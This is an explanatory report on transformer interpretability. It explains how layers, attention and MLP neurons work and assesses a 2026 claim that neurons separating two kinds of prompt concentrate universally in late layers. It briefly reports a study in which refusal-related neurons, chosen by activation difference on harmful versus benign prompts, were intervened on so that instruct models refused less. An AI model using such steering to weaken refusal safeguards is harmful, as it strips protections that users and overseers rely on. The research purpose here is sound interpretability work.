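# Whether transformer language models tell content apart mainly in their final layers

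## How a transformer processes a prompt, and what it means to locate a function in it

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It processes the text in a fixed series of stages, called layers, usually numbering from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). All layers of a model have the same design but different learned weights, so researchers who study these networks' internals often want to know which layers do what. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) proposed that the units that respond most differently to two kinds of prompt are mostly in the last few layers, a pattern they called universal. To judge that claim, a reader needs to know what a layer does and where in a network a function can be located.

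Given the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model should continue with "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so the model can't reliably choose the verb from the last word alone. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses this prompt and its singular version, "The key to the cabinet", and divides the task into three steps. Parts of the network must register the subject's number, carry that information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and favour the verb form that fits.

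### From tokens to logits

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This prompt has five, at positions 0 to 4: "The", "keys", "to", "the", "cabinet". For each token, the model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) in a table of embeddings. In Pythia-1b, one of the models Yao and colleagues studied, each vector has 2,048 numbers. At this point, the vector at position 4 represents "cabinet" and contains no information about "keys".

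Each of the five vectors now starts its own column, and each layer adds its output to every column. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running sum in each column as a residual stream, a channel that does no processing itself but carries each layer's output to later layers. A layer "reads" from the stream when it takes the current sum as input and "writes" to it when it adds its output.

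A layer has two parts, attention and a small feedforward network known as the MLP. In the pre-norm design, which is standard in current models, they act in this order:

h' = h + attention(norm(h))

h_next = h' + MLP(norm(h'))

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, h' is the stream halfway through, and h_next is what the following layer receives. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size. It acts only on the copy that goes into attention or the MLP. The stream itself stays unscaled, and, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, point out, it tends to grow with depth. (Pythia models depart slightly from this scheme: attention and MLP both work from the same h, side by side, and the layer adds both results. The additive structure is the same.)

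In these equations, each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it. Subtracting h from h_next leaves the layer's contribution, which is its attention output plus its MLP output, and the stream after the last layer is the embedding plus all the layers' contributions. Whatever L2 adds is still part of the sum at L12, unless a layer in between adds a vector that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and neurons do this. This complicates locating a function, because a property that is easy to read from the stream at L12 may have entered it ten layers earlier.

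Only attention moves information between positions. The MLP applies the same weights at every position, and at each one it has access to that position's stream and no other. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the position it is updating, a head computes a query vector, and for that position and every earlier one it computes a key vector and a value vector. The weight that position i gives to position j comes from how well query and key match:

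score(i, j) = (query_i · key_j) / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, passes it through an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at position i. Later positions are off limits, so information flows only from left to right. In the example, a head at "cabinet" that puts most of its weight on "keys" can copy the fact that the subject is plural into the stream at "cabinet". Pythia-1b has 8 heads in each of its 16 layers, 128 in all.

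A head reads the streams as they enter its layer, so what the MLP of L10 adds at "keys" is available at "cabinet" only from L11 on. What the last layer adds at "keys" never reaches "cabinet". It can affect only the prediction of the word after "keys", because the model predicts the next word at every position and uses each position's final stream only for that position's prediction. The subject's number must therefore be present at "keys" before the last layer begins, and some head must then carry it to "cabinet", however late the model chooses between "is" and "are".

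After the last layer, the model rescales the final stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one score per possible next token. A softmax turns them into probabilities. All the probabilities share one denominator, which cancels when one compares two words:

log( p(are) / p(is) ) = logit(are) − logit(is)

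Yao and colleagues measured agreement using the left-hand side, averaged over many prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the right-hand side. The two sides are the same quantity, so the studies are easier to compare than their notation suggests.

Because the final stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) splits them into one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original embedding. The split is exact only if one treats the last rescaling as a fixed factor. The term for a given head in L9 measures how much that head directly raised the logit for "are". The embedding's term at position 4 depends only on "cabinet", so without its layers the model could use only which words tend to follow "cabinet".

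### Neurons, positions and depth

The units in the claim by Herring and colleagues are MLP neurons. An MLP expands its input into a much larger set of hidden values, applies a nonlinear function to them, and projects the result back down to the width of the stream. A neuron, in the usage of Ferrando and colleagues, is one of those hidden values after the nonlinearity. In Pythia each neuron has one weight vector for reading and one for writing. Llama and Qwen models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has three vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, define its activation as

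activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where x is the rescaled stream and Swish(z) is z times the sigmoid of z, a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative z and close to z itself for large positive z. The neuron then adds its activation times a third vector, w_out, to the stream. A neuron thus has a fixed direction in which it writes, and the prompt determines only how far it goes in that direction.

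The input product also determines the activation's sign. If the gate product is 3 and the input product is 2, the activation is about 5.7, because Swish(3) is about 2.86. If the input product is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector rather than adding it. A gate product of −1 gives a small activation with the opposite sign to the input product, since Swish(−1) is about −0.27. An average activation near zero can therefore mean that a neuron hardly responds, or that it responds strongly in both directions.

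Pythia-1b has 8,192 neurons per layer and 131,072 in total. Each runs at every position, and a neuron that is active at "keys" may be inactive at "cabinet", so Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions as two separate nodes of a circuit. The five-token prompt therefore has 655,360 places where a neuron could contribute. Locating a function means, roughly, identifying which of these places and which attention heads are responsible for a given prediction, and a full answer gives their positions as well as their layers.

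Many researchers examine only the final position, the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. This is sensible because the logits for that prediction are computed there, but it leaves out four fifths of the grid in the example, including every neuron at "keys". In a chat model, the developer's template wraps the user's message in marker tokens, and the final position holds the last of these, which opens the model's reply. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured at the position just before the first word of the answer in chat-formatted models, and at the last token of the input in models without a template.

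This report numbers layers from 0, so a 16-layer model runs from L0 to L15. Some researchers, including Ferrando and colleagues, start at 1. A layer's number shows how close it is to the output only if the reader knows how many layers the model has. Weng and colleagues therefore compare models by relative depth, which is the layer's number divided by the number of the last layer. L13 in a 16-layer model has a relative depth of 13/15, or 0.87, which is close to the output. In a 32-layer model such as Llama 3.1 8B, L13 has a relative depth of 13/31, or 0.42, which is short of the middle. Similarly, "the last three layers" make up 19% of the smaller model's layers but 9% of the larger model's.

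### Base models, instruct models and contrast sets

Developers train a language model in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Further training to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline some requests produces an instruct model. When Herring and colleagues gave the base version of Llama-3.2-1B the prompt "How do I pick a lock?", it repeated the question over and over, while the instruct version refused to help. Since the two versions have the same layers and the same number of neurons, researchers can compare corresponding parts to see what the second phase changed. Weng and colleagues did this for 18 such pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

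To find where a model registers some property, researchers usually build a contrast set, two groups of prompts that differ in that property, and look for internal differences between the groups. They can attribute those differences to the property more confidently when the groups match closely in everything else.

Prompts for studying grammatical agreement can be matched almost perfectly. "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" differ only in whether the first noun is singular or plural. Yao and colleagues generated 400 such pairs from templates to find the relevant units, and a separate 192 to test them.

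A pair of prompts about capital cities might be "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", where the model should answer "Paris" and "Rome". Only the country changes. Comparing questions about capitals with questions about something else would test a different ability, recognising the kind of question rather than retrieving the fact. Arora and colleagues used a harder question about capitals, asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, so the model has to identify Texas before it can answer "Austin".

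The refusal contrast is the least controlled of the three. Herring and colleagues compare harmful requests such as "How do I pick a lock?" with benign ones such as "How do I bake a cake?". These differ in topic and vocabulary as well as harmfulness, so a neuron that separates them could be responding to locks or kitchens rather than to harmfulness. Averaging over many prompts removes incidental differences like these, but not systematic ones, such as the words about theft and break-ins that harmful requests tend to share.

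In all of these pairs, both prompts end in the same token, which is "cabinet", "is", a question mark, or a marker from the chat template. The embeddings at the final position are therefore identical, and the difference between the two prompts there is exactly zero when the stream enters L0. Attention has to bring the difference in from earlier positions. At "keys" and "key", the prompts differ before any layer has run, because the two words have different embeddings. The architecture allows a head to carry that difference to the final position as early as L0 or near the end, in L14, and MLPs at either position can process it before or after the move. Experiments are needed to determine in which layers the difference arises when a model treats two kinds of prompt differently, and whether the answer is the same for every kind of content.

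## The claim that late-layer concentration is universal

Herring and colleagues at the AI company Nous Research published measurements of this kind in May 2026. Their paper is mainly about refusal and puts the counts of neurons in each layer in an appendix. But they draw a broad conclusion from these counts, calling late-layer concentration "a universal property of content discrimination" and tracing it to pretraining.

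### How the study selects neurons

In each contrast set, they call the prompts that have the property under study positive and the others negative. They record the activation of every MLP neuron at the final position of each prompt. The activation difference of neuron j in layer ℓ is

δ(ℓ, j) = mean of a(ℓ, j, x) over positive prompts − mean of a(ℓ, j, x) over negative prompts

where a(ℓ, j, x) is the neuron's activation on prompt x. They then rank all the model's neurons in a single list, regardless of layer, and keep those with the largest absolute differences. Suppose one neuron averages 1.4 on harmful requests and 0.2 on benign ones, a difference of 1.2. It ranks below a neuron that averages −0.9 and 0.6, because the ranking ignores the sign and 1.5 is larger than 1.2.

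The method also excludes neurons that respond strongly to almost anything, meaning those among the top 0.1% of activations on at least 80% of a varied set of prompts.

For the layer counts, the paper uses eight prompts per side and keeps 200 neurons, but elsewhere it keeps 0.1% of all neurons. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, according to a configuration table in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025), so 0.1% would be 131 neurons, and 200 is about 0.15%. The 200 may come from the software, since it is the default in Nous Research's public code, *neural-steering*.

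### The layer counts

They report counts for two models, Llama-3.2-1B with 16 layers and Qwen2.5-3B with 36, and for three contrasts: refusal, capital cities and subject-verb agreement. The table combines their results. The last column shows how many neurons are in both the base model's 200 and the instruct model's 200.

| Model | Contrast | Last 3 layers, base | Last 3 layers, instruct | Last quarter, instruct | Shared neurons |
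|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Refusal | 82.0% | 87.0% | 90.0% | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Capitals | 89.0% | 86.5% | 92.0% | 29 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Agreement | 80.5% | 82.5% | 87.5% | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refusal | 72.5% | 58.0% | 95.0% | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Capitals | 61.5% | 68.5% | 100.0% | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Agreement | 62.5% | 57.5% | 97.0% | 24 |

If selection did not depend on depth, the last three layers would hold 3/16 of the selected neurons in Llama (18.75%) and 3/36 in Qwen (8.3%). For refusal in the instruct models, the observed shares are about 4.6 and 7 times those baselines. The highest possible ratios, with all 200 neurons in the last three layers, are 5.3 for Llama and 12 for Qwen. For the last quarter of layers, the baseline is 25% in both models, and the observed shares are between 87.5% and 100%. By this measure, the concentration is large and appears in every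 row.

The concentration builds up differently in the two models, though. In Llama, the last quarter is L12 to L15, so subtracting the share of the last three layers from that of the last quarter leaves the share of L12. L12 has 6 of the selected neurons (3%) for refusal in the instruct model, 11 for capitals and 10 for agreement. An even spread would put 12.5 in each layer, so L12 has fewer than its share even though it is four fifths of the way through the model. In Qwen, the same subtraction gives the share of L27 to L32, which for refusal is 37%, or about 12 neurons per layer, compared with 5.6 for an even spread. The selected neurons therefore start to pile up abruptly in Llama, at L13 or later, and more gradually in Qwen.

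The paper's summary, that the neurons concentrate in "the final ~10% of layers", fits its results poorly. A tenth of Llama's layers would be 1.6 layers, but the table's figures for Llama cover the last 19% and the last 25%. A tenth of Qwen's layers would be 3.6, so its last three layers are close to a tenth of the model, but between 31.5% and 42.5% of the instruct model's selected neurons lie outside them. "Mostly in the last fifth" would describe both models better.

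### The argument from the counts to a universal pattern

Herring and colleagues don't set out their reasoning in steps, but to get from these counts to their conclusion one needs three premises:

1. The neurons that differ most between two kinds of prompt lie in the last layers.
2. Those neurons are the circuit that makes the distinction.
3. Three contrasts and two small models can stand for content and language models in general.

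If all three hold, models in general tell content apart mainly in their last layers. The claim about pretraining also requires evidence that base models show this pattern.

### Which neurons count as most different

The table supports the first premise if "most different" means the largest raw difference in mean activation. That measure depends on a neuron's scale. If one neuron's activations are always ten times another's, its difference is also ten times larger, but it separates the two groups of prompts no better.

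With only eight prompts per side, scale also affects how much noise gets into the ranking. Suppose a neuron has nothing to do with the contrast and its activation varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between its two averages then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(1/8 + 1/8) = σ/2

so a neuron with σ = 4 will typically show a difference of about 2 by luck alone. It would outrank a neuron with σ = 0.1 and a true difference of 1, whose activations on the two sides hardly ever overlap. If activations vary more in late layers, both real and accidental differences will be larger there. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) gives some reason to expect this, since it reports that average absolute activation rises with depth in much the same way for different subjects. Herring and colleagues report no run with the prompts' labels shuffled, which would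 show how many late neurons the method selects when there is no real contrast to find.

Other researchers working with similar data have treated this as a reason not to rank neurons across layers. *RACE* (2026) scores neurons differently, on coding and mathematics problems, and also finds the high scores in later layers. It concludes that a single sorted list "would be dominated by late-layer neurons" and that scores from different layers aren't directly comparable, so it selects a fixed number of neurons from every layer. That procedure couldn't produce a late-layer concentration, so it doesn't test whether one exists.

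The closest thing to an independent test uses a score that ignores scale. *Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts at the last token and ranked neurons by the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen benign one. A score of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't separate the groups, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In the example above, the neuron with σ = 0.1 would score almost 1. The noisy one would score about 0.64, assuming normally distributed activations, so their order would reverse.

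With this ranking, the top 2,500 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B were most numerous in layers 12 to 16 of 32 and gradually became fewer towards the end. In Qwen2.5-7B, most were in layers 15 to 21 of 28. Few were in early layers in either model, so the results are consistent in showing that the neurons which best separate harmful from benign requests come after the early layers, but they differ on whether those neurons are in the middle or at the end.

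It isn't a clean replication. Zhao and colleagues measured the gate and input products separately, before the nonlinearity and multiplication that produce a neuron's activation as defined here. They kept only neurons that were more active on harmful prompts, and removed those that also responded strongly to general knowledge questions. They also used larger models. Any of these choices could have moved the peak, so testing whether the scale-free score is responsible would require changing them one at a time. For now, the first premise holds for raw differences in two models, but may not hold for other reasonable definitions of "most different".

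### Whether the selected neurons make the distinction

The paper calls the selected neurons a circuit, but it selected them without a causal test. If the subject's number reached the final position at L9, many later neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key" only because their input differs. Those neurons may use the distinction, repeat it, or have no effect on the choice of verb.

Methods for finding causes usually combine the activation difference with a second quantity. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an attribution score that is high only if a neuron's activation differs between two inputs and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference. A neuron with a difference of 3 and an effect on the chosen output of 0.01 per unit contributes roughly 0.03, while one with a difference of 0.5 and an effect of 0.4 per unit contributes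 0.2. The second neuron therefore ranks higher by attribution, although the first ranks far higher by raw difference.

Herring and colleagues motivate their study of neurons by citing Arora and colleagues, who found that small sets of neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a task. But Arora and colleagues select neurons by attribution, so their result doesn't carry over to neurons selected by raw difference. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) suggests that the choice of method matters a lot. It compared several ways of identifying neurons that a model can do without, and found attribution methods two to four orders of magnitude more accurate than selection by activation, by magnitude or at random. This evidence is indirect, because finding dispensable neurons is a different task from finding those that separate two groups of prompts.

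The study includes some causal evidence. Intervening on the selected neurons made instruct models refuse less often, while base models' behaviour changed little. This supports the second premise for refusal in instruct models, at least for the selected set as a whole. The paper has no similar test for capitals or agreement, and it doesn't compare the late neurons in the set with the earlier ones.

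Even neurons that affect the output may not be where the information first becomes available. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) uses MLP neurons to predict whether a model's answer is a factual hallucination. When neurons could be selected from any layer, most came from the middle and late layers. The experiment then restricted the selection to layers up to a given depth and raised that depth step by step. Accuracy improved as middle layers became available and levelled off before the final layers were added. *NeuroActiSep* suggests that many highly ranked late neurons carry overlapping information. The task differs from those in the table, but the result shows that most of the useful signal can be present earlier even when later neurons dominate the list.

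The counts also leave out all attention heads and every MLP neuron at earlier positions, including any that detect that "keys" is plural. They can therefore show where the largest differences lie among the MLP neurons at the final position, but they can't show that the model tells singular from plural mainly in its last layers.

### From two small models to all models

The word "universal" appears in the caption to a figure about one model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The three contrasts have similar profiles, with most neurons in L14 and L15, and Herring and colleagues take this similarity to confirm that the pattern is general. But the profiles would also be similar if they had little to do with content, for example if the last layers did the same work for every prompt or had larger activations. Three similar profiles from one model aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

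The paper prints only the refusal prompts, so the contrasts it used for capitals and agreement are unclear. The capitals contrast could be between countries or between kinds of question, which would test different abilities. Readers also can't check whether the two sides of each contrast end in the same token, which affects the result when all the measurements come from the final position.

The harmful and benign refusal prompts match well in form, with "How do I", "Write" and "Explain how to" appearing equally often on both sides. But half of the prompts don't end in a question mark. Without a chat template, the final position in those prompts holds the last word, such as "tire" in the benign "Explain how to change a tire" or "friend" in "Write a thank you note to a friend", and the harmful prompts end in other words. With eight prompts per side, a few such nouns could produce a large activation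 difference.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. The study covers 16 models with up to 72 billion parameters, but it gives per-layer counts only for the two small architectures and leaves the per-layer analysis of larger models to future work. It also lists the wrong number of layers for all four larger architectures. It gives 16 for Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, where *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 32 and 80. It gives 36 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, where the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 28 and 80. The wrong figures match the two small models, so this may be a copying error. It doesn't affect the table above, but it would distort any statement about relative depth in the larger models.

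Nous Research has released some layer data for one of these, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its web page *Model Neuroscience* plots 200 neurons with large refusal differences and correctly lists 32 layers. An older version of the plot, *Refusal Circuit*, stated that the 200 neurons were 0.087% of the total, which would be right for 16 layers of that width. The newer page corrects this to 0.044%. The plotted neurons lie in 15 layers between L11 and L31. L11 has a relative depth of 0.35, so the range begins well before the middle of the model. Most of the neurons could still be near the end, since the range doesn't show how many are in each layer. The company also describes the plot as a sample separate from the article's statistics.

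Earlier research offers less support than the paper implies. Its introduction cites *Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) as having found safety-related signals in late layers. Chaudhury studied Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two models in the table, by copying activations from a tuned version into the base version, one layer at a time, and measuring how far this shifted the base model towards responses that people preferred. The shift was concentrated around L8, in the middle of the model, and the late layers showed little of it. Since this measures what tuning changed, it doesn't contradict the counts of Herring and colleagues, but it isn't evidence for a late location either.

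### Base models and pretraining

Base models show the concentration in every row of the table, with 61.5% to 89% of the selected neurons in the last three layers. This is good evidence that a model doesn't need post-training to show the pattern. The paper also describes the pattern as "present identically in base models", but the shares differ between base and instruct models. In Qwen, the refusal share falls from 72.5% in the base model to 58% in the instruct model, or from 145 neurons to 116. The other five shares change by 2 to 7 percentage points, some up and some down.

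The drop of 14.5 points may reflect a real change in how the model handles harmful requests after post-training, or it may be an accident of the prompt set. If the selected neurons were independent draws, the drop would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But the neurons aren't independent, because the same few prompts determine the whole list, and the study doesn't repeat the selection with other prompts.

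The same gap in the evidence affects the overlap figures. Between 8.5% and 29% of an instruct model's selected neurons were also in the base model's list, and Herring and colleagues infer that fine-tuning replaces the individual neurons but keeps the pattern across layers. Two random sets of 200 neurons from Llama-3.2-1B would share only about 0.3 neurons (200 × 200 / 131,072), far fewer than the 17 to 39 observed. Much of the excess remains after allowing for late-layer concentration, since random sets with as many neurons in the last three layers as the two refusal lists would share about one neuron there. So a substantial part of the selection survives post-training. It is unclear whether post-training changed the rest, since two different sets of eight prompts might give lists that differ just as much within a single model.

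The presence of the pattern in base models also does not show that models learn it in pretraining. It could come from the architecture, and a network with random weights might then show some of it before any training. Comparing a base model with its untrained starting point would settle this, but the study begins with models that have finished pretraining.

### Stated limitations and attempts to repeat the work

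Herring and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They note that the standard tests of whether a circuit accounts for a behaviour don't directly apply, because their method uses raw activation differences rather than attribution. They test only the Llama and Qwen families, and leave open whether the method works for behaviours other than refusal or for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their MLP units. Nous Research adds that comparing circuits in base and instruct models "could clarify how these behaviors develop", which is more cautious than the paper's statement about pretraining.

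The released code makes it fairly easy to repeat the selection with shuffled labels, other prompts or larger models, but as of early December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of the layer counts or a direct reply to them.

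## Five meanings of "where the discrimination happens"

When researchers write that a model tells two kinds of prompt apart "in" certain layers, they can mean any of five things. The first is that the neurons there respond most differently to the two kinds. The second is that a classifier can tell the two kinds apart from the activations there. The third is that units there push the output directly towards one answer. The fourth is that changing those units changes the output, directly or indirectly. The fifth is that the model fails without them. These measures can pick out different layers of the same model even if every measurement is exact, as a small invented example shows.

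### An eight-layer example

Imagine a model with eight layers, L0 to L7, that uses three units to continue "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". A neuron in L1 takes the value +1 at a plural noun and −1 at a singular one. A head in L5 copies the subject's value to the final position. There, a neuron in L7 reads the copy and takes the value +5 or −5. Each unit of this neuron's activation raises the margin, logit(are) − logit(is), by 0.6, and nothing else affects the margin directly. The whole computation is

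margin = 0.6 × a(L7) = 0.6 × 5 × a(L1)

so the margin is 3 after "keys" and −3 after "key".

Herring and colleagues rank neurons by activation difference, which is 1 − (−1) = 2 for the L1 neuron at the subject and 5 − (−5) = 10 for the L7 neuron at the final position. Both neurons therefore respond to number, but the difference doesn't measure how much either one matters. In a gated MLP, dividing a neuron's w_in by 10 and multiplying its w_out by 10 leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Doing this to the L7 neuron would cut its difference to 1 and put the L1 neuron at the top of the ranking.

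Decodability is the accuracy of a probe, a linear classifier that researchers train on the activations at one place:

accuracy(ℓ, i) = share of test prompts x where sign(w · h(ℓ, i, x) + b) = z(x)

Here h(ℓ, i, x) is the residual stream at position i after layer ℓ, z(x) is +1 for plural and −1 for singular, and w and b come from a separate set of training prompts. Suppose the embeddings identify each noun but have no common direction for plural nouns, so that a probe trained on some nouns fails on new ones. At the subject, the probe's accuracy is at chance after L0 and perfect from L1 on, and at the final position it is perfect from L5 on. A property usually stays readable once it has entered the stream, so the layer where accuracy first rises is informative, but high accuracy after L7 is little evidence of what L7 itself does. Probe accuracy also doesn't show whether the model uses that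 information.

The direct effect of a unit u is the change in the margin M when u takes the value it has on the other prompt, x', while every other unit keeps its value on x:

DE(u) = M(x; a_u → a_u(x'), all else fixed) − M(x)

Going from "keys" to "key", the direct effect is −10 × 0.6 = −6 for the L7 neuron and zero for the L1 neuron. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that only units at the final position can have a direct effect, because a signal from any other position must first pass through an attention head. A neuron at the subject's position therefore always scores zero, however important it is. Direct effect locates the last step of a computation. When McGrath and colleagues tested Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind model, on factual prompts, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect.

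For the total effect, one makes the same swap but lets all later layers respond:

TE(u) = M(x; a_u → a_u(x')) − M(x)

Researchers call this procedure activation patching. In the example, swapping any of the three units turns 3 into −3, a total effect of −6. The second prompt determines what the swap can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the units that deal with the landmark, while activations from an Italian version of the prompt find those that deal with the language. The direction of the swap can matter too. If a later unit needs both of two inputs, breaking either one changes the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. If one input is enough, restoring either brings the answer back, but breaking only one has no effect.

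Loss under ablation measures what the model loses when a fixed value c, either zero or the unit's average, replaces the unit's activation:

loss(u) = M(x) − M(x; a_u → c)

Ablating any of the three units, meaning setting it to zero, removes the whole margin of 3, so the model scores "are" and "is" equally. Ablation removes everything the unit carries, while a swap changes only what differs between the two prompts. If the L5 head also copied the fact that the subject is a noun, ablating it would stop that copying too.

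| Measure | L1 neuron, at the subject | L5 head | L7 neuron, at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 2 | applies to neurons only | 10 |
| Probe accuracy at that position, before and after the layer | 50%, 100% | 50%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Direct effect of a swap | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Total effect of a swap | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| Loss when set to zero | 3 | 3 | 3 |

This model tells singular from plural in its last layer, L7, when measured by activation difference or direct effect, but not when measured by decodability, which doesn't increase at all in that layer. L1, L5 and L7 matter equally when measured by total effect or ablation loss.

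Herring and colleagues record activations only at the final position, which would distort the result further. There, the L1 neuron processes "cabinet", which is singular in both prompts, so its value is −1 both times and its difference is zero. The ranking would contain only the L7 neuron, so 100% of the selected neurons would be in the last layer, even though the model detects number in its second layer.

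### Attribution scores as estimates of total effect

Measuring total effects is slow, because each swap needs its own run of the model. Testing every MLP neuron of Llama-3.2-1B at one position, for one pair of prompts, takes 131,072 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies each unit's change in activation by the gradient of the margin, which is the rate at which the margin responds to a small change in the unit:

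attribution(u) = (a_u(x') − a_u(x)) × ∂M/∂a_u

The L1 neuron changes by −2 and the margin moves by 3 per unit, so its score is −6. The L7 neuron changes by −10 and the margin moves by 0.6 per unit, so its score is also −6. The gradient corrects for scale. If we rescaled the L7 neuron as before, it would change by only −1, but its gradient would be 6, so its score would still be −6.

The estimates are exact here because the example is linear. Suppose instead that the L7 neuron levels off, with an activation of 5 × tanh(3 × a(L1)). Swapping the L1 neuron still changes the margin by −5.97. But the curve is nearly flat at a(L1) = 1, so attribution patching estimates the change as −0.18, and the neuron that detects number appears not to matter. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways in which attribution patching misses important units. One of them resembles this example and occurs when attention is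 saturated, so that small changes hardly affect it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in attribution patching to the response of the network after the unit, rather than to the unit's own nonlinearity. They tested models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Correcting only for the curvature at the unit made the estimates worse, while correcting for the curvature of the whole downstream network reduced the error. An early unit has more of the network after it, so its attribution score may be less reliable than a late unit's, and a low score in L1 is weak evidence that nothing happens there.

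Relevance patching, or RelP, reduces the problem by taking the gradient from a linearised copy of the model. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, run the model on a prompt as usual and then treat some of the quantities it computed as constants. These include the divisor in each rescaling step, the attention weights, and the sigmoid factor in the Swish function. Where two varying quantities multiply each other, as in a gated MLP, they halve the gradient. Without this rule, each factor in 3 × 2 = 6 would get credit for the full 6, and the credit would add up to 12. The copy gives the same output as the original on that prompt, but its gradients no longer vanish where a curve flattens. The score is

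RelP(u) = (a_u(x') − a_u(x)) × ∂M/∂a_u, with the gradient from the linearised copy

In the tanh example, RelP holds the ratio of the L7 neuron's output to its input constant at 4.98. The L1 neuron's score is then −2 × 4.98 × 0.6, or about −5.97. This matches the true effect because the curve is symmetric around zero, but in general RelP is an approximation.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects of real swaps on indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model should complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. These outputs combine the contributions of a layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues extended RelP to single neurons, including those involved in agreement.

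### Decodable information that the model doesn't use

In the eight-layer example, the stream at "keys" still contains the subject's number after L7. A probe would decode it there perfectly, but the head in L5 has already copied it and nothing uses it again, so swapping it then would not change the verb.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses, in models small enough to check thoroughly. They trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on strings of nested brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ). To close a bracket correctly, a model must find the most recent one that is still open. The basic strings had 20 kinds of bracket and up to 10 open at once. The models chose correctly at least 98% of the time, even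 when the matching bracket was 10 or more positions back.

A probe could partly decode the number of open brackets, or depth, and in the basic model its estimates had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. But removing the probe's directions from the stream did not reduce accuracy in four harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention head's access to the one matching bracket reduced accuracy by 0.967, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while blocking its access to a random position reduced it by 0.014.

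The model apparently does use the directions the probes found to decide where to attend. When Sharma and colleagues removed these directions from the head's queries and keys, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The earlier experiments may have suggested that the model ignores them because the probes read the stream from the final layer, by which point the head has already found the match. The experiments are therefore better evidence that a model may not use information at the place where a probe finds it than that the model never uses it.

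An older experiment fits the same explanation. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, which predicts words from the context on both sides. A probe of its last layer could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they removed this information, BERT's word prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. It fell to 62% when they removed information about parts of speech, which a probe could read with 92% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end.

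A probe can also pick up something that merely correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks activations down into thousands of separate features. Of the 100 features that best matched the probe's direction, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features in both groups flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that were only in the probe's group flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. So most of what a probe detects may not affect the model's answer even when some of it does, and the probe's accuracy doesn't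 show how much of it is causal.

### How ablation can mislead

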